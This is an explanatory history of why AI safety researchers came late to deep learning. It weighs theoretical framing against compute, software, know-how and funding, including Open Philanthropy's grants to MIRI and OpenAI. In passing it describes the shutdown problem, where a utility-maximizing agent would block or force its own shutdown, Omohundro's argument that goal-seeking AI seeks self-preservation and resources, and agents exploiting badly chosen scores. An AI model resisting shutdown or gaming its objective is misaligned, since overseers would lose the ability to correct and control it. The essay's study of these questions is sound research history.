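# Why AI safety researchers came late to deep learning: explanations other than theoretical framing

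## What the delay was and how it has been explained

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Deep learning is the technique behind most of the well-known AI systems since 2012, when it began to overtake other methods of machine learning. Neural networks became a main object of AI safety research only between about 2016 and 2020, and people who have thought about this delay disagree over what caused it.

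A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers. The programmer picks the examples and the measure of error, but researchers have to work out afterwards what the trained network does internally, and often can't.

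The idea behind deep learning is decades old. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of AI safety, attributes the 2012 breakthrough to better hardware, which finally let people build networks large and deep enough to work well.

"AI safety researchers" here means people whose stated aim was to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including human extinction. In 2012 there were very few of them, and most worked at one of two places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders first planned to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. MIRI's main programme became agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making,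 meant to hold for any AI design. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, studied large risks to humanity in general, including AI. A few individuals worked outside these two organizations, such as Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources.

### The chronology

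The table lists the main events in deep learning alongside what safety researchers were doing at the time. Most of it follows Burden et al. and *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Year | Deep learning | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, classifies photographs much better than earlier programs | Largely theoretical work, mostly at MIRI and FHI |
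| 2013 | A network learns to play Atari video games | Forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive |
| 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; an online forum for agent foundations opens |
| 2015 | The Atari work appears in *Nature* | A conference in Puerto Rico; the founding of OpenAI |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; a small safety group forms at DeepMind |
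| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a network that generates text | Argument over whether OpenAI should release it in full |
| 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, a much larger successor | Further discussion of what such models mean for safety |

The 2014 row is hard to explain. Technical work on AI safety was picking up two years after AlexNet, but the forum that opened that year was for agent foundations rather than deep learning.

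### How long it lasted

The length of the delay depends on what one takes as its end, and the choice is worth several years.

One way to date the end of the delay is by the first paper to put safety questions in the terms of machine learning. The obvious candidate is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016, which gives a delay of four years. That figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on whose papers count.

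At the end of 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built a bibliography of the field, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they had not been worried about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society). They excluded, for instance, research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misreads them. That research is about how neural networks fail, so it sounds like safety work. Counting it would put the first paper before 2016 and make the delay shorter.

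A first team is a more demanding marker than a first paper, since a paper can be a side project. The best early headcount comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It reports that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in the field in 2014. FHI concentrated on broad strategy, and MIRI followed a technical agenda that "placed little emphasis on deep learning". By the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, while OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. So the delay again comes to about four years, or nearer five if the team must also have produced something. The figures rest on hearsay about hiring that DeepMind had not confirmed. Several of the key people had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and similar groups, so not everyone on these teams was new to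 the field.

The point at which neural networks took up most of the field's output is harder to date than the other markers. Dating it would take a count of papers by year and method, and Riedel and Deibel come closest to supplying one. They list 73 technical papers from safety-focused organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, or 92 and 82 with everyone else included. They had no satisfactory explanation for the fall, though papers they had not yet found, or the pandemic, may account for some of it.

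The count doesn't settle the question. Riedel and Deibel put decision theory and the robustness of trained systems in the same "technical" category, and leave finer categories for later work. They also aimed for full coverage only from 2016, after the years when the neglect was supposedly worst. And a lot of the field's thinking never became a paper. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, describe researchers sharing ideas across different media for speed. Riedel and Deibel counted 125 blog posts and other web items for 2019 and 161 for 2020, while the number of papers fell, though they call their selection of web items haphazard.

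Neural networks could also have gained a majority of the papers without any researcher changing subject, because MIRI, the largest theoretical group, had mostly stopped publishing. Near the end of 2018 it announced that it would no longer publish its research by default, and the only MIRI papers that Riedel and Deibel list for 2020 had first appeared as preprints years earlier.

In early 2017, AI Impacts still described MIRI's agenda as the largest coherent research project in the field, and wanted more senior researchers to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda. By 2023, Burden et al. treated MIRI's mathematical work as an exception in a field that had mostly moved to studying current networks. It seems fair to guess that the majority shifted sometime between 2017 and 2020, a delay of five to eight years, but the evidence also allows a later date.

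Burden et al. themselves date the start of the change earlier. They describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, with a growing amount of empirical work after that. On that account, the delay before the first signs of change was only about two years.

These figures all describe a tiny group. MIRI, the biggest research team, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 300 full-time researchers in 2022. When the field was as small as it was in 2016, three people changing jobs could move a marker by a year.

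### The framing explanation

The best-known explanation of the delay, the framing explanation, is that researchers thought of an advanced AI as an agent that maximizes a utility function, and that this led them to questions to which neural networks did not seem relevant.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximizer weights the utilities of each available action's outcomes by their probability and takes the action with the highest total. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes the purest version of such an agent. Its utility function is fixed, and no feedback can change it. Its planner is a separate module, so in principle any planner could be attached to any utility function.

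This was a respectable way to think. Burden et al. point out that AI research at large was already modelling its systems as rational agents that maximize expected value, and that safety researchers adopted the same approach in the 2000s. The approach also produced results, including Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis": if goals and planning ability are separate, a very intelligent machine could have a worthless or terrible goal. If the machine plans well, it will tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal is.

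The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI worked on, is a good example of research inside this picture. The designers of an agent with an off switch must decide how much utility it gets from being switched off. If the value is too low, the agent does better by stopping people from reaching the switch, and if it is too high, by making them press it. Burden et al. report that setting the value so that the agent is exactly indifferent to being switched off also fails, because the agent then has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

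That argument applies however the agent is built, whether it is a neural network, a hand-written program, or a design nobody has thought of yet. This is the central point of the framing explanation. To someone working on the shutdown problem in 2013, AlexNet was a program for labelling photographs. It made no plans and had no incentive to stay on, and experimenting on it would not have shown them which utilities to write down. If neural networks turned out to matter, it would be as a better planner, and the argument did not depend on how the planner worked internally.

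According to this explanation, the picture also led researchers to overlook questions about how an AI gets its goals. A trained network picks up whatever goals it has in training, not from a utility function that somebody wrote, and those goals may differ from what its designers intended. A participant in the discussion of *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a powerful agent's behaviour roughly fits the description of a maximizer. The second is that an AI has an explicit utility function when someone first turns it on, and maximizes it from then on. The second claim rules out an AI that learns what to value, so a researcher who assumes it has little reason to study training, which is most of what there is to study in deep learning.

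I think it is fair to say that the maximizer picture was widespread.

 

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* states that most approaches of its time assumed an AI that maximizes expected utility. A later paper, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, restates older arguments about misaligned AI for readers who know machine learning, by describing how a network might be trained.

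It is less clear whether the picture caused the neglect. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind the Atari player, trains a system to maximize expected reward, so safety researchers who were preoccupied with maximizers might have been expected to find it fascinating. Defenders of the framing explanation can answer that the old picture blurred the difference between reward in training and a goal in the finished system. If so, the picture made neural networks easy to overlook but did not rule them out. The evidence from timing is also thin, because nearly everyone in the field before 2014 worked at two institutions that differed from machine learning laboratories in much besides their theory of agency.

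### The rival explanations

Several other causes could have left the same record:

- Compute and models: experiments worth doing needed hardware and trained networks that small non-profit groups did not have.
- Money: budgets were too small to pay for engineers and experiments.
- Membership: the field had attracted mathematicians and philosophers, and they did the kind of work they were good at.
- Outside dismissal: machine learning researchers mocked or ignored worries about advanced AI, which made working with them costly.
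- Doubt about deep learning: a sensible person in those years could expect the technique to stall well short of general AI.
- Deliberate choice: researchers could have worked on neural networks and decided not to, because they thought theory had to come first or because they feared speeding up AI.

The difference between these explanations matters most for what would have shortened the delay. If researchers lacked compute, money or skills, a large grant and a few engineers in 2013 should have led to safety research on neural networks soon afterwards, whereas if the cause was their theoretical framing, MIRI would have spent the grant on more decision theory.

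Some critics deny that there was any culpable delay, partly because of when they think deep learning became relevant. Burden et al. note that most AI systems stayed narrow, with a separate model for each task, and that large language models were the first to come near being general-purpose. If deep learning became relevant with GPT-3 in 2020, rather than with AlexNet, then safety teams were in place about four years beforehand.

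Other critics defend the theoretical work. According to Burden et al., MIRI reasons that people are already far better at building trained networks than at understanding them, so making such systems safe will be very hard and first requires a rigorous account of intelligence. On that view, researchers who kept to mathematics after 2012 were doing the right job. A few critics would add that the later move to neural networks was the mistake, because it helped speed up AI. Burden et al. do not expect MIRI's mathematical framework to be ready in time if deep learning leads to superintelligence fairly directly, because such frameworks take a long time to develop.

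## Computing power, trained models and software

The most concrete version of the resource explanation is that safety researchers lacked the means to study neural networks, whatever they believed about agents and utility functions. In its strongest form, the argument is that there was no good time to start until about 2019. In 2013, a small non-profit would have had to buy graphics cards, write some of its own training code, and learn a craft that only a few laboratories had mastered. A few years later the software was much better, but by then the most impressive networks belonged to companies and took millions of dollars' worth of hardware to train. The questions that safety researchers cared about most, such as whether an AI would deceive people, also made no sense for a program that labelled photographs.

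Much of that is true, but cost, access, software and know-how hindered work on different questions at different times.

### The cost of training

AlexNet was cheap to train. Krizhevsky trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, using two NVIDIA graphics cards (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The cards were an ordinary consumer model, and a full training run took five to six days.

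DeepMind trained the networks of the 2015 version of AlphaGo on 50 graphics processors for about four weeks, partly on positions from 30 million games that the program had played against itself. OpenAI used 10,000 of NVIDIA's data-centre processors for GPT-3, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI.

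OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is the best-known attempt to measure this growth. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second for a whole day. For AlexNet, the estimate multiplies the number of cards by the speed of each card in petaflop/s, the length of the run in days, and the share of their top speed that the cards probably reached:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

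Counting the network's arithmetic operations directly gives a similar figure, 0.0054. The table shows some other figures from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same analysis. These were meant to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three. The AlphaGo Zero figure is based on OpenAI's finding that it took about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlexNet |
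|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0058 | 1 |
| The Atari player | 2013 | 0.000027 | about 1/200 |
| Generative adversarial networks, which produce images | 2014 | under 0.006 | about the same or less |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | 79 | about 14,000 |
| The first transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 2017 | 0.089 | about 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor | 2017 | about 1,700 | about 300,000 |

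On these estimates, the computation in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have increased sevenfold. Most of the increase came about because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. For the results from 2012 to 2014, researchers mostly used between one and eight graphics processors. By 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that growth at this rate would soon make the largest experiments unaffordable.

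OpenAI's trend line came from only 15 systems, and it now looks too steep. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) examined 123 systems and found that training computation had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. They also found what looks like a separate group of very large networks, trained by large corporations, that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as other networks of their time. They first sorted the systems into the two groups by intuition and are not confident in the division. If it is roughly right, the largest networks have been out of reach of ordinary researchers since late 2015, three years after AlexNet.

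Cost alone does not easily explain the delay. Frontier work was cheapest between 2012 and 2014, when safety researchers were doing the least with neural networks, and it became vastly more expensive during the years when they began using them. Their move to companies that owned the machines is a good explanation of where the work happened after 2016, but it doesn't explain why hardly anyone in the field bought two graphics cards in 2013.

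The smaller training runs in the table matter more here than the larger ones. Training the Atari player took about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's computation, and the player was the closest thing at the time to the maximizers in safety researchers' theories. The figures leave out failed attempts, which can use far more computation than the final run. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, but only about sixty six-day runs could have fit in that year, and he did them at home.

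### Access to trained models

Researchers who can't afford to train a network can still study one that somebody else has trained. This was possible early on for image networks. Krizhevsky shared his training code, according to a Packt textbook. The exact 2012 version of AlexNet became public only in 2025, because Google had bought its creators' company and owned the rights, but Hsu mentions many re-creations. From 2014, people could also download trained image networks. DeepMind published a description of AlphaGo but did not release the trained networks.

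OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the others in stages, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion weights. Outside researchers therefore waited nine months for the full model, but once they had its weights on their own machines, they could look inside the network, change it, and train it further.

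Access to GPT-3 was more restricted. In June 2020 OpenAI offered an interface through which approved users sent text to the company's servers and received text back. They could use it to see how GPT-3 answered a question, but not to examine the inside of the network or try a different way of training it.

Lack of access to trained models became a serious barrier only around 2019 and 2020, when much of the AI safety field had already turned to neural networks, so it can't have caused the neglect of deep learning in 2013. Limited access probably helps explain why so much of the later work took place inside companies, where researchers had the weights.

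Universities had the same problem. In an addendum to its analysis, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of research were becoming so expensive. By 2022, Sevilla and colleagues considered cutting-edge machine learning inseparable from large computing budgets and the expertise to use them. The companies have since spent far more than any university can. Ngo quotes an estimate that the capital expenditure of five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in oil and natural gas production.

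### Software and know-how

Krizhevsky had to write his own code for the graphics cards using CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming them, which was released in 2007. Over the next few years, free software packages made most of this work unnecessary.

| Package | Public release | What it removed from the work |
|---|---|---|
| Theano (University of Montreal) | by 2010 | Deriving by hand how each weight affects the error, and writing separate code for graphics cards |
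| Caffe (University of California, Berkeley) | late 2013 | Programming a standard image network from scratch, since a text file could describe it |
| TensorFlow (Google) | November 2015 | Rewriting a program to move it from one machine to many |
| OpenAI Gym | April 2016 | Building games and simulated tasks in which to train an agent |
| PyTorch (Facebook) | early 2017 | Fixing the whole calculation in advance, which made mistakes hard to find |

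Theano was available before AlexNet, so the limits of early software never ruled out work on deep learning. They did make it harder for beginners, but that difficulty shrank quickly. OpenAI Gym probably made the most difference to safety researchers, because many of their questions concerned agents and it let newcomers train agents in ready-made environments. TensorFlow and Gym both appeared within about a year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is consistent with software having held the field back. But OpenAI's founding and AlphaGo's victory fell in the same months, so the timing is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

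Training neural networks also took know-how, which is harder to date than software. Rif Saurous was a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002. He recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, was friendly with the group and used to visit and show them impressive results. Whenever the group tried to reproduce the work, their networks failed to train. LeCun had what Saurous calls "training taste", and they didn't know how to imitate it. They fell back on convex optimization, in which a method that keeps improving its answer can't get stuck at a merely local best. It had better theory and was easy to train, and the group let each advantage reinforce the other.

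Saurous is recalling events from more than twenty years ago, and he admits that some of them still confuse him. They also took place a decade before AlexNet, when there was much less shared code to learn from. But a strong laboratory in direct contact with the expert still gave up, and a few mathematicians without that contact would have found the work at least as hard.

His story also makes the resource explanation more compatible with the framing explanation than it first appears. A group that fails to train networks has a practical reason to prefer theory, and the theory it adopts then gives it an intellectual reason to stop trying. If something like this happened in AI safety, lack of skill and the picture of AI as a utility maximizer could have reinforced each other.

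Yet computer vision researchers overcame the same obstacles quickly. Hsu reports that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Many of these researchers were also at universities and had built their careers on other methods. But AlexNet had outperformed those methods on their own task, so they knew what they would gain by learning to use neural networks. Safety researchers had no comparable result to motivate them.

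### Whether the models were good enough to study

A more fundamental version of the argument is that many safety questions are about behaviour that early networks weren't capable of, so no experiment on those networks could have answered them, even if researchers had the graphics cards, code and skill to run it.

For example, suppose someone tells a language model to summarize an article without exaggerating, and it exaggerates. If the model is a good one, it may have understood the request and done something else, which is a failure of training. If it can barely write a paragraph, it probably didn't understand, and the experiment has measured only its lack of ability. Studying deception also requires a capable model, because a program that produces false sentences at random isn't lying. So does training a model by having people judge its answers to moral questions, since the answers have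 to be good enough to judge.

People who led this work have described their motives in these terms. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and pushed for larger language models, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo takes the remark from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. He takes a similar recollection by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Irving's group had struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI, applied the argument to the field's whole past in its first paper. It argued that researchers should tackle a problem directly if they can, but that they had an excuse for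 not doing so earlier because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation".

A lack of suitable trained models probably explains some of the delay. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were still debating in 2019 whether anyone would ever get an AI to understand human values. The leading approach at the time was reinforcement learning in simulations, and a system trained to play Atari games was not much help with that question.

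Ngo distrusts these justifications. He thinks the researchers' engineering work was hard to tell apart from the work of a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more powerful, and that many of them were finding reasons for what they already wanted to do. He also understands that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher at OpenAI, opposed the push for larger models internally while Irving supported it. If so, two people with the same aim, working at the same company with the same computers, disagreed about whether safety research needed stronger models.

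Researchers could also have experimented earlier on simpler versions of the questions. Training from human feedback began with agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments. In 2019 Ngo, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked at DeepMind on training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions in ordinary language, though Ngo says he got little done. Researchers could use such work to test whether a method of giving feedback functioned at all, but not to find out what would happen when a system understood its instructions well enough to look for loopholes in the wording.

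Size may have mattered less than Irving's remark suggests. Ngo quotes OpenAI's later report on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights, slightly fewer than the full GPT-2, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This suggests that Irving's group was held back partly by the lack of a method. It doesn't prove that the experiment would have worked in 2019, because the smaller model was trained on much more text than GPT-2 and its developers had bigger models to practise on.

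The larger difficulty is that Amodei, Irving and Anthropic were discussing a later period. They were explaining why people who already worked on neural networks wanted better ones, not why researchers in 2013 had left networks alone. Better evidence would be an account from a safety researcher of those years who considered an experiment but dropped it because the available networks were too weak.

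### What was possible in 2013, 2016 and 2019

In 2013, lack of know-how was probably the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of software. The cost of hardware mattered much less, at least for small experiments. Researchers could already study how image networks fail, as the first work on adversarial examples did, and could also look inside them. A paper published that year visualized what image networks had learned, and OpenAI estimates that the training for it took one graphics card 12 days. This work is close to what safety researchers now call interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Experiments on agents that learn from a score were harder, though DeepMind's Atari player showed that they needed little computation. Nobody could study deception or instructions in open-ended language, whatever their budget.

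By 2016 the software was good and free, and a newcomer could learn from a great deal of published code. A small group could train agents in simulated worlds and study, for example, how they exploit a badly chosen score. It could not have reproduced AlphaGo, but few of the field's questions required a system that strong. Most research on language was still beyond a small group's means.

Cost and access became the main obstacles in 2019, mainly for questions that had just become testable. An outsider could experiment on GPT-2 by the end of that year, but anyone who wanted to know how a much stronger model would respond to human feedback had to work at one of a handful of companies or wait for one of them to offer access. Lack of money and access is therefore a good explanation of the delay in research on language models, and may be nearly the whole explanation. It is a poor explanation of the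 delay in research on image networks and small agents, because safety researchers could have run those experiments several years before many of them did.

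## Small budgets and who received the money

AI safety organizations may have been unable to afford people who knew how to use graphics cards for deep learning. The cards themselves may have been cheap in 2013, but technology companies paid high salaries to people with that skill. The whole AI safety field spent less than $2 million in 2014.

### What the field spent

The best figures come from Sebastian Farquhar, whose estimates AI Impacts published in February 2017. Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, not the year a donor announced the grant. The table gives his results in millions of dollars.

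| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| **All technical research** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in rationality | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** |

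Farquhar assumed that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that price, the field's entire technical budget for 2014 would have paid for about three people:

$950,000 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 3.2

The field would have had to drop all its other technical work to hire them. If it had given up its strategy research as well, it could have hired almost six.

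One way to date the end of the delay is by the arrival of DeepMind's safety team in 2016. That team had hardly more than three people, so a team of three would still have been enough to change the chronology. The field could just about have paid for one in 2014, but only by giving up the research it already thought most important.

The $300,000 figure may also be too high. Farquhar calls it a very loose approximation and remarks that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit post for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much afterwards. By that reckoning, the non-profit researcher cost about $30,000 a year, and the 2014 budget would have supported about thirty of them. Someone who could train neural networks and would accept a low salary for the cause probably cost somewhere in between.

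The other figures are also rough. Farquhar estimated the companies' spending from conversations with some of their researchers and with people elsewhere. For one large set of university grants, he assumed the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. He left out mainstream computer science, such as work on verifying that a program does what its designers intended. The zero for universities in 2014 therefore means he found no academic project whose stated purpose was AI safety. Some academics may well have been doing relevant work under other names.

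MIRI, the only non-profit in the table with a technical research programme in 2016, had a small budget but substantial reserves. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the field's largest funder, MIRI took in $1.6 million in 2015 and spent $1.65 million. In 2016 it had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. At Farquhar's figure, one machine learning researcher would have cost less than a fifth of MIRI's 2015 budget.

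MIRI also had wealthy contacts. Richard Ngo recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, at an event that MIRI and Thiel co-hosted. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, later invested in DeepMind, although Ngo notes that one of Thiel's partners was mainly responsible for the investment. At least some of the wealthy people who listened to MIRI were willing to fund work on neural networks, but their money went to a company that was trying to build general AI.

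MIRI's plans for more money are partly on record. Nate Soares, its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years' reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI wanted to put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open technical problems, up to about $5 million. Open Philanthropy's summary of the plan has no separate item for computers or engineers. Some of the new researchers might have worked on machine learning, since MIRI had announced a second agenda on it in May 2016, but Soares was not short of money for that work.

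### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a priority in March 2015. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff explain that machines might match human performance at a wide range of tasks within the century, and that misuse or accidents could then be catastrophic. These are the grants that matter most for the delay:

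| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1.19 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.5 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $0.5 million for one year |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |

Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety to the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organization concerned with global catastrophes. The institute was about to distribute the first part through an open competition. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) puts the planned round at about $6 million, more than three times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Open Philanthropy contributed money to fund more of the proposals.

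The Berkeley grant helped launch a centre under Stuart Russell, a well-known AI professor, to study how to make AI systems act in line with human values. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the time, describes it as Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to the field so far. The grant was 11 times as large as the one MIRI received the same year.

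Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research carefully. It asked for MIRI's best recent work and received five results, all on agent foundations. Four of them dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped judge the work, and most found it technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

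Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided to give about $500,000 for one year. It offered a grant at all partly because its own assessment might be wrong, and because MIRI had explained the problem of giving AI the right values when very few others were thinking about it. It also thought MIRI might bring more technical people into the field, and that MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better than the old one. But Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI had any special advantage in machine learning, because only one person on its staff, a recent hire named Jessica Taylor, had hands-on experience.

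MIRI (2016) found most of the reviewers' criticisms reasonable, or at least thought that the disagreements would take longer conversations to settle. It also thought the reviewers had undervalued two of the papers, which had led directly to logical induction, a more important result on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI was still writing up that result.

Logical induction soon brought MIRI much more money. Open Philanthropy explains in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) that it raised its support largely because of a very positive review of this result. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was the first such person the foundation had found who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look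 like a special endorsement of MIRI. It remained sceptical on balance but aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum the foundation had refused a year earlier.

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support in return for a partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. The foundation wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money paid for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could have far more influence than any organization that worked only on risks. It also disclosed that OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised the foundation on technical matters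 and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered less to OpenAI than the approval of a respected funder. The $30 million is a poor measure of spending on AI safety research because most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI itself.

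### Too little money, or the wrong recipients

The complaint that the field had too little money is easily confused with the complaint that the money went to the wrong people. A shortage of money might explain why nobody hired a machine learning team in 2013. The choice of recipients is harder to connect with the delay, because critics disagree about who the right recipients were. Someone who wanted earlier work on neural networks might say that MIRI received too much of the money before 2015, while Ngo thinks it received too little afterwards.

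Ngo's *What just happened?* is mainly about how safety researchers helped make AI more powerful, and it isn't a neutral history. Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he is defending a kind of research he wants people to fund. He admits this, but adds that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years ago. He published the series without first showing it to most of the people it discusses.

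Ngo criticizes Open Philanthropy for letting prestige guide its grants. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and gave them little weight, largely because nobody with impressive credentials endorsed them. He changed his mind after eminent people praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have learned from this that prestige had misled him for eight years. Instead, Karnofsky gave most of the money to prestigious institutions, and in 2017 MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding. Ngo considers MIRI's early warnings strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, and he argues that a funder willing to back long shots should have given it more money than it could use.

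The size of the grants fits this account, but it also fits some of the reasons Open Philanthropy gave. Ngo describes the 2016 grant as, to a significant extent, payment for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy did want to compensate MIRI for that time, but said this was only part of its thinking and would not have justified the full $500,000.

Open Philanthropy was also reluctant to provide too large a share of any organization's income, which limited what it could give to a group that spent $2 million a year. OpenAI had other backers, but Ngo replies that they donated only about $133 million of the $1 billion they had pledged, so Open Philanthropy ended up providing more than a fifth of OpenAI's charitable funding. That is still a smaller share than the half of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy aimed to cover from late 2017. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million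 in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

Ngo has a stronger case about how Open Philanthropy formed its opinion. Its four technical advisers on MIRI's work were Christiano, Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. As MIRI pointed out, all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the main alternative to MIRI's agenda. They may have been right about agent foundations, but they had a stake in a competing agenda. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, was the most favourable to MIRI. The later increase also depended heavily on one reviewer's standing in machine learning. But a funder who can't judge the mathematics has to trust somebody, and an expert's verdict on a particular result is better evidence than a famous person's association with the organisation.

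Wei Dai, who had criticized MIRI's plans when most of its online followers supported them, replied to Ngo that MIRI had made strategic mistakes for about as long as Karnofsky had. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. According to Dai, a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build it.

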